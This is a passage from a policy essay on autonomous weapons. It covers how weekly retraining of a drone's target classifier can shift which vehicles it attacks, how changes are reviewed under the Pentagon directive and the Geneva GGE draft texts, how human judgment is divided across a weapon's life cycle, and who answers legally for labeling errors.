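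| Version | Average score for covered pickups | Change from previous version | Change from approved version | Above the firing threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | – | – | No |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.06 | No |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.30 | No |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.33 | Yes |

All eleven updates pass, and the twelfth version attacks trucks that the first would have ignored. A test that records only whether the drone attacks would show no change until the last update.

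Overall accuracy could rise even if updates made the system worse at recognizing one type of vehicle. If 100 of 10,000 test images show civilian pickups with covered cargo, and the first version classifies them all correctly but the twelfth gets them all wrong, those errors lower accuracy by 1 percentage point. If the eleven updates between them also correct 150 errors on other vehicles, overall accuracy still rises by half a percentage point.

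The new behavior might be right where the footage came from, if most covered pickups there carry ammunition. But the developers send the model to every unit, including one in a farming district where such trucks carry vegetables. Operators judged individual trucks, annotators or software turned those judgments into labels, and a release manager saw a change of 0.03, but nobody decided that all covered pickups should become targets.

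As worded, the Directive covers this case because it compares a modified weapon with the one that the senior reviewers approved. Eleven minor updates can add up to a substantial difference, but the Directive contains no instruction to add them up, and a service that compares each version only with the previous one will miss the total change. In the example, comparing with the approved version would stop the process at version 3, nine weeks before the drone's behavior changed. This works only if the testers score covered pickups separately, and to do that they need a reason to suspect that these trucks matter.

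### Whether speed and review conflict

War creates strong pressure for frequent updates. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Developers were using such footage to train models to recognize targets. A force with that much new footage has little reason to wait a year between versions when the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks. These figures measure the supply of data, not how often a particular weapon gets a new model, so the weekly cycle above is only an illustration.

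American policy in 2026 also favors speed. The January memo that ordered "all lawful uses" clauses set a goal of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. An instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction encourages the use of AI to write and modernize software but requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and components must keep monitoring performance while AI capabilities are in operation.

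The instruction fits written code better than retraining. If an AI tool lowers a drone's firing threshold from 0.9 to 0.85, an engineer can read the changed line and ask why. Retraining may shift millions of parameters slightly, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from reading them. The approver needs to compare what the old and new versions attack, but the instruction's general requirement for performance benchmarks would not necessarily provide that comparison.

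Frequent updates also limit how many times each version can be tested. If the software changes weekly, a range that runs 20 live trials a day can complete only 140 on each version. Even if none fails, the weapon's failure rate could still be about 2.1 percent (3/140). Testers can reuse earlier evidence for parts that have not changed, such as the fuse and the navigation system, and they can rerun thousands of stored images overnight. But they can't assume that the twelfth version is as reliable as the first, even if the first succeeded in 30,000 trials.

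The conflict is real for updates that expand what a weapon attacks, but much weaker for those that make it attack less. If engineers raise the threshold or remove excavators from the target list, the main risk is that the weapon misses real targets. A service could release such a correction for a truck-hunting drone the same day and finish testing later, but doing the same for a ship's missile defense would be dangerous.

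### The Geneva clause on learning during a mission

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS called on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The clause concerns changes the weapon makes itself, so it would not cover the twelve weekly versions, because people retrained the model and released each one.

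The provision's scope also depends on what counts as a mission parameter. If a drone learns in flight to classify excavators as tanks, its target list still contains the entry "tank", but that entry now covers more objects. The reference to machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to include such cases, but the provision would not cover them if a parameter is only what the commander typed in.

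Some participants in informal discussions had doubts about the word "significantly", according to the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. A few also wanted changes to AI systems to lead to new personnel training and technical support, which would help operators whose knowledge of a model's weaknesses is many versions out of date.

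By the final session, the clause allowed a substantial modification of the mission parameters if a human carried it out or authorized it. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be anyone, such as an employee of the manufacturer who approves new parameters that the weapon proposes. It therefore wanted the text to specify a human operating the system, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. That change would have given the decision to someone who could know the circumstances of the attack.

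Israel wanted the clause to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful updates may take place within preset legal and technical limits without real-time human involvement. That reasoning fits a drone that switches to a second search area its commander has already approved. But Israel's wording would also let a weapon change its own targets without human approval, and people might discover only after the attack that the change was unlawful. China feared that the clause implied constant human control and left no room for reliable authorization in advance. The United States called the clause problematic in practice and in law, while the United Arab Emirates supported it as a way to preserve human control over substantial changes.

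According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair replaced "substantially" with a form of "material" because he found the earlier word ambiguous. The clause was numbered 37(d) at the time and appears to have become paragraph 36(d) of the adopted report. According to the 4 September transcript, Türkiye interpreted 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions, expressly including "self-protection and navigation", within parameters a person has already authorized.

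This reading is sensible for navigation. A drone does not need permission to fly around a storm if it stays within its approved area. Self-protection is harder, because it could mean turning away from an air-defense gun or attacking it. If a drone sent against tanks can also fire at whatever threatens it under a general authorization to protect itself, the clause no longer restricts much. A commander can avoid this by specifying which defensive actions the authorization covers.

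### "Significant", "substantial" or "material"

A separate clause in the December draft asked states to review changes that people make to a weapon if they have a "significant impact" on how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September the wording was "substantial", and Belgium, Mexico and other delegations had concerns about the term. Mozambique thought "material" would be clearer, and Britain called materiality the more familiar standard in legal review, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September.

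The choice between "substantial" and "material" could matter for the pickup trucks. Reviewers looking for a "substantial" change may measure its size, and 0.03 is small. In many areas of law, a fact is material if it could affect a decision, so reviewers using that test would ask whether the lawyers who approved the first version might have decided differently had they known about the change. A shift of 0.03 could be material if it moved a common civilian vehicle past the firing threshold, while a complete redesign of the drone's battery might not be.

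Neither word specifies which version to compare with. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security came closest to specifying one when they proposed that reviews ensure "continued compliance", which suggests following a weapon over time. Ukraine defended the separate clause as a safeguard and wanted any new wording to keep existing and new AI capabilities distinct. It is unclear how much of the clause remained after the United States and Russia opposed it.

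### China's position on self-learning

China has proposed treating some kinds of learning as a sign that a weapon is unacceptable. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve, meaning that they learn through interaction with their environment and expand their functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. A 2018 Chinese paper used much the same list to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general.

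This addresses a real danger, but the category is very narrow if a weapon must have all five characteristics. A drone that learned on its own to attack ambulances would fall outside it as long as somebody could switch it off. Few militaries would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so they would lose little by giving it up.

China's criterion, "beyond human expectations", is also difficult to test. A developer might expect a learning drone to change its scores for trucks without being able to predict which trucks it will attack. The weapon with the weekly classifier does not learn on its own, and each step is close to what the developers expected. The criterion would therefore not cover it, even though the result would surprise the officials who approved the first version.

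### Plans for changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have faced the same problem, since a program that detects tumors can improve with new scans. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. For AI devices, the FDA expects the manufacturer to describe its planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

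The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Act does not cover military systems, but the same method could also be applied to them.

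Such plans are compatible with the Directive, because a version within the scope of an earlier approval needs no new senior review. Reviewers could define that scope precisely. For the drone, they might allow retraining on new images of approved target types, provided that the firing threshold stays at 0.9 or above and no vehicle type's score changes by more than 0.05 from the reviewed version. They could also require the service to keep every version and its training data, and set the plan to expire after six months. Version 3 would then go back to the reviewers because of the covered pickups, while the service could field an update that only improved recognition of tanks in snow within days.

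Other parts of the medical model would transfer less well. A hospital can often check a program's finding against a biopsy or a later scan, whereas a military may never learn who was in a truck it destroyed. An enemy can also disguise itself to exploit a known weakness in the software, which a tumor cannot do. The FDA neither makes nor uses the devices it approves, while the Department of Defense may specify a weapon, approve its change plan and use it in combat. An independent test office could provide some of the missing separation between these roles if it had enough staff.

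A plan also requires officials to judge changes before anyone has made them. Judging in advance is reasonable for a narrow adjustment with a clear test, such as correcting for a new camera's brightness, but it is a poor basis for letting a weapon learn new kinds of targets in flight, because testers would have to examine every version the learning rule could produce.

The most urgent updates may be unplanned, since an enemy will try to do something the planners did not expect. If the enemy starts moving ammunition in covered pickups, operators can select individual pickups as targets after looking at their surroundings, while reviewers examine the new version of the model. The service can then respond to the change without rushing out a model that attacks every covered pickup.

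## Whose judgment the law requires and who answers for errors

Before a drone attacks, people have judged which vehicles to label as tanks, how high a score the drone needs before it fires, and whether the test results were good enough. A government that wanted fewer operators could argue that these judgments satisfy its policy, so nobody has to judge the attack itself. The Directive's wording rules out this argument because it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise judgment. The Geneva elements are less specific. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Italy described the human role in them as one that people exercise "directly or indirectly", and a decision made in a laboratory could count as indirect.

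The main dispute is over how much of the commander's and operator's role developers' judgment can take over. Hardly any government claims that developers' judgment is enough by itself.

### The case for counting earlier judgments

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The paper distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommended strike has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Automation can also carry out a person's intention better than the person could. The paper's example was a system in fighter aircraft that takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground and hands back control once the danger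 has passed.

Two councils that advise the Dutch government on foreign policy and international law reached a similar view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They placed human control in a "wider loop" that includes design and planning as well as a commander's decision to attack. The weapon may select and attack targets without a person, but people have programmed the target criteria, chosen the weapon for the mission, weighed the expected civilian harm and decided to deploy it.

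Several governments argued along these lines on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Israel listed system design among the ways of exercising human judgment, together with operational parameters, mission planning and activation. Canada said people could act before or during an attack. Britain warned that focusing narrowly on one point in the life cycle would miss an important category of governance and control. The United States objected to a phrase about limits set by "those responsible for the use" of a weapon, because the people who can limit its effects may not be the ones responsible for its use. This is often true of trained models. For example, only a developer can add a class for ambulances to a classifier that lacks one.

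The argument runs as follows:

1. The purpose of human judgment is to make the effects of an attack match what commanders intend and the law allows.
2. People can achieve this by building their judgments into the weapon beforehand, sometimes more reliably than by checking in the last seconds.
3. So these earlier judgments count toward the human judgment that the policies require.

Few critics deny that human work during training can be more reliable than a human check during operation. The Patriot crew of 2003 had a minute to decide and got it wrong. Critics instead dispute the premise that human judgment is only a means to a good result, which would imply that it doesn't matter whose judgment it is. A good result isn't enough if the law also requires particular people to judge.

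### The case for judging each attack

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" have the main duties of precaution, including the duty not to launch a disproportionate attack. In the ICRC's view, people must control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", because existing rules require users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC told the delegates on 1 September that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

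Article 36, a British organization named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, gave a related reason in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). It argued that the law attaches duties to individual attacks. If a single decision could cover a weapon that strikes many targets over a wide area for days, the meaning of "attack" would become so broad that the commander's legal judgment would mean very little. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that proportionality requires case-by-case judgment and that programmers cannot foresee every case.

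Suppose a drone detects a tank beside a house with four people in it. If the tank is about to fire on a bridge full of evacuees, destroying the tank may justify a serious risk to the people in the house. If the tank has broken down and its crew has left, the same risk is probably excessive. The drone's camera may show the same picture in both cases. A developer could program the drone to hold fire when it detects more than a certain number of people, but the right number depends on the military value of destroying the tank at the time.

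This argument has three premises:

1. The people who plan or decide upon an attack have the duties of precaution and proportionality.
2. They can fulfill these duties only by judging the facts of that attack, such as who is nearby and what the target is worth.
3. Developers, testers and approving officials do not plan or decide upon the attack, and they do not know those facts.
4. So their judgment cannot fulfill these duties, although it can help the people who have them.

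Israel denied that IHL requires a human determination for each use of a weapon, and wanted the Geneva text to concentrate on the legal outcome that IHL requires rather than on a particular way of reaching decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality, which concerns the harm that an attacker can expect. A commander who expects a strike to kill fifty people for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb turns out to be a dud. Somebody therefore has to form an expectation about the harm, and the outcome alone can't show whether an attack was lawful.

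The premise about developers also has exceptions. If an engineer retrains a classifier overnight on images of one port because the commander plans to raid it in the morning, the engineer knows the place and time and is arguably helping to plan the attack. A person's task matters more than their job title. But most developers finish their work long before anyone has an attack in mind. States that have argued about who has these duties have focused on military rank. Until 2005, Switzerland had a reservation accepting the duties only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit. Britain declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so, and an annotator has neither.

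On proportionality, the case for judging each attack is stronger. It leaves the American and Dutch argument largely intact, since that argument shows only that earlier judgments contribute. The two conflict when a government uses those earlier judgments as a reason not to assess the attack itself, which the United States has not asked to do. On 1 September it named three measures as always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm.

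In practice, speed may still leave too little time for the later judgments. Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, argued that faster autonomous technology, and the pressure to gain a military advantage from it, would eventually make the Directive's standard of human judgment ineffective and irrelevant. This is plausible for the seconds after activation but less convincing for the decision whether to use the weapon, which a commander can often take an hour to make even if the weapon reacts in milliseconds.

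### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, neither of which depends on when a person intervenes. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in its design or use understands the system's capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

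Human involvement can be limited to training or to operation. In a training-only arrangement, a team might label its images carefully, record every decision and pass every test. An alarm from a border sensor then launches a drone automatically, without any commander considering the attack. In an operation-only arrangement, a military might buy a model from a supplier that kept no records and give an operator five seconds to approve or reject each target.

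| | Training only | Operation only |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The drone responds to reasons the team foresaw, such as sparing buses, but not to a clinic that opened beside the tank last week | The drone responds to the operator's reasons only if the operator notices a mistake within five seconds |
| Tracing | The team understands the model but not what it will do in this place | The operator may know the place but doesn't understand the model |

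Both arrangements fail, for nearly opposite reasons. Tracing allows the responsible person to be a designer, so the theory is closer to the Dutch wider loop than to the ICRC's reading of Article 57. But it requires real understanding, which rules out an operator who is there mainly to sign. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how such people tend to absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

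The test doesn't specify how much tracking is enough or whose reasons are relevant. A drone that carries out an unlawful order exactly as given is still very responsive to its commander's reasons. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding a missing link between people and a weapon than for deciding whether an attack was legal.

### The life-cycle clause

In 2019 the experts at the Geneva talks agreed on a guiding principle that people and machines may interact at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. Their 2023 report affirmed that states must comply with international humanitarian law throughout that cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists the exercise of judgment over the operational context by a human operator or commander among the points the group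 considered as a possible basis for consensus.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that context-appropriate human judgment and control were needed so that the *use and effects* of the weapons would comply with international law. A separate provision listed such judgment and control "across the lifecycle" among the things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Read together, the provisions made judgment during development an addition to the judgment needed in use, so a state could not have cited a well-trained model to excuse the lack of human judgment in an attack.

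In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the phrase about additional obligations to be removed from the heading of that list, because the list also included legal reviews, which many states already have a duty to conduct.

Even the ICRC, the strongest defender of judgment in each attack, considered work on the weapon indispensable, because it thought human control would not be meaningful without testing and reliability requirements. On 1 September Norway proposed stating that people may exercise control "at different stages of the system's life cycle". Under a different paragraph, states were asked to take the elements into account throughout design, development and use. Peru supported the elements but did not want this paragraph read as weakening the duties set out before it, according to the United Nations transcript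 of 2 September.

The adopted text no longer refers to design and development, as Human Rights Watch reported, so the clause on judgment across the life cycle was probably not kept as a separate requirement. If it wasn't, governments that want to count developers' judgment have lost their clearest support in the text, apart from the word "indirectly", while those that want people to take more care during development have lost a clause requiring states to ensure it.

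### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The chair's proposal of 1 September reversed the order of the two nouns. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Britain also preferred the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need, while human judgment is critical for applying the law.

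Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine controls itself. Later that afternoon, Finland came close to describing such a machine when it pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return for the people who launched it, but that the "self-control of the system" in an autonomous weapon can still abort the attack after that point. This would be valuable, for example in a drone that turns away when it detects a child. But the drone's rule would still reflect a developer's judgment, and the drone would apply it only as well as its model recognizes children.

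Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered the same day, recommended linking "human" to both nouns. Belgium recalled that the old phrase was already a compromise for countries that had wanted "meaningful human control". Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

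The next sentence, which mattered more than the word order, let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", based on an attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with IHL. Sri Lanka saw "indirect" as a loophole that could let programming before a mission replace supervision. Bangladesh wanted to ensure that human involvement would not become "merely remote or procedural".

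Israel thought the condition too strict because it could require a human determination for each use, and proposed adding "measures implemented prior to use" to the factors that count. Norway thought it too lenient because, although a determination before activation might be enough in some attacks, the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the condition by concluding in good faith that an attack will be lawful, yet have no means of restraining the weapon afterward. It distinguished acting with care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

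Ireland therefore proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this is impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway supported the Irish idea but read it more narrowly. In its reading, whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. This version is the most workable because it would add no duties for a ship's crew in the seconds of a missile attack, but people would still need a way to call off a drone that searches a town for hours.

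It is unclear, even from the chair's summary, which of these views prevailed in the adopted text. The United States praised the paragraphs for explaining how the two concepts relate. Panama regretted that the report lacked some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Australia similarly described control and judgment during the debate as a means of complying with IHL, not a separate obligation. Russia wants to let each state choose its own forms of control, which suggests a similar view.

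Even if all three are right, developers' judgment does not replace the attacker's. A text that creates no new duties leaves existing ones in place, so Article 57 of Additional Protocol I still applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack. Russia is a party to the protocol, so although it may choose its forms of control, it may not choose one in which nobody assesses proportionality. For states outside the protocol, such as Türkiye and the United States, the duty has to come from customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Türkiye, however, declined to acknowledge that the report's "must" clauses reflect settled custom.

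### Following a mislabeled excavator

Suppose an annotator at a supplier labels sixty photographs of tracked excavators as tanks because the instructions do not mention excavators. The supplier's spot check happens to miss these photographs. The military's testers use labels from the same supplier, so they score the model as correct when it classifies an excavator as a tank. A commander unaware of this sends a drone that uses the model to search an industrial district, where it destroys an excavator and kills the driver.

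Nobody in this story needs to have been reckless. Suppose that a labeling error of this kind has a 20 percent chance of getting past the supplier, a 30 percent chance of getting past the testers and a 50 percent chance of getting past the commander. If the checks are independent, the chance that it gets past all of them is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

Of 100 such errors, three would lead to a wrongful attack, although every check caught at least half of the errors that reached it.

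The annotator could hardly be liable under international criminal law. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, and a careless label involves neither. An annotator who mislabeled excavators to get construction workers killed might be guilty of aiding a war crime, and national sabotage laws might also apply. An employer can dismiss a careless annotator, but dismissal gives the driver's family no remedy.

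The supplier is easier to hold liable, mainly for its customer. A defense ministry can demand a corrected model or its money back if the contract set a standard for the labels. The family would find it much harder to sue the supplier in an American court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known only to the supplier. A supplier that knew about the excavators and didn't warn the government would lose this protection.

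A weapon's manufacturer might escape liability for an error because the attack took place in combat. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims under an exception in American law for the armed forces' combat activities in time of war.

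Testers and approving officials answer mostly to their own institutions. American military law can punish service members who neglect their duties, even if the neglect was unintentional, while civilian employees face workplace discipline. An investigator can fairly easily show that a tester skipped part of the test plan, but would find it much harder to show that the tester should have thought to include excavators in the tests, particularly when the standard is "sufficient confidence".

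The law of war addresses commanders most directly, but an honest mistake is usually a defense for them too. Under the law on command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. For commanders' own decisions, Ukraine reminded the delegates on 1 September of the "reasonable military commander" standard used by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the *Galić* case (2003), that tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

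Whether the commander is to blame therefore depends on what they were told. A commander who sent the drone to a construction site after reading that the model confuses excavators with tanks could be in serious trouble, but one who never received the warning probably would not be. So if developers keep poor records, or the department withholds them from the people who use the weapon, the commander also becomes harder to blame.

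Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that nobody could be held responsible for the actions of fully autonomous weapons, since neither programmers nor commanders could foresee what the weapon would do. This gap in responsibility is real, but part of it exists even when people select the target and fire the weapons, as they did in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. An American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people, after the crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, saying the errors were unintentional.

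Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, however many people were involved, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The driver's government would have to show that the attack broke a rule, for instance because better tests were feasible and would have exposed the error, but it would not have to prove that any individual intended harm. It would also need a court with jurisdiction or an opponent willing to settle. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

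### Accountability for use and for development

On 2 September 2026, the Geneva experts discussed which of these people an international text should mention. The draft told states to ensure individual accountability for "means and methods" of warfare. Ukraine proposed the words "for the use of means and methods", according to the United Nations transcript of that day. Ukraine also considered "development, acquisition, and use", but thought this unnecessary because the paragraph on legal reviews already covered the earlier stages. That paragraph covers them only partly, because a review obliges the state to examine a weapon but does not make any individual answer for bad data.

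IHLYI, an observer organization, argued instead that the "private sector" may include individuals who design, program or test a weapon, and that their role deserves attention where their conduct meets the standards for responsibility under international law. It wanted states to address accountability before a weapon is in use, not only once it is in use. It also noted that criminal law can punish only what a law has already defined as a crime, so states would need national legislation that specifies the forms of individual responsibility.

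Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. This is convincing for individuals, since it would be unfair to punish a commander for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. It is less convincing for states, which can owe compensation even if every person acted reasonably, provided that the attack as a whole broke a rule. A week after the adoption, France listed the practical implementation of accountability among the points the experts still had to work on.

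Making developers criminally liable for every wrong label would be unjust and would give them a reason to hide mistakes. A narrower law could require them to keep the labeling records and give the military a signed list of the model's known weaknesses, which would go to every commander who uses the weapon. If the list includes errors on excavators, a commander who sends the drone to a construction site can't claim ignorance. If the supplier knew about those errors and left them out, investigators would know to question the supplier.
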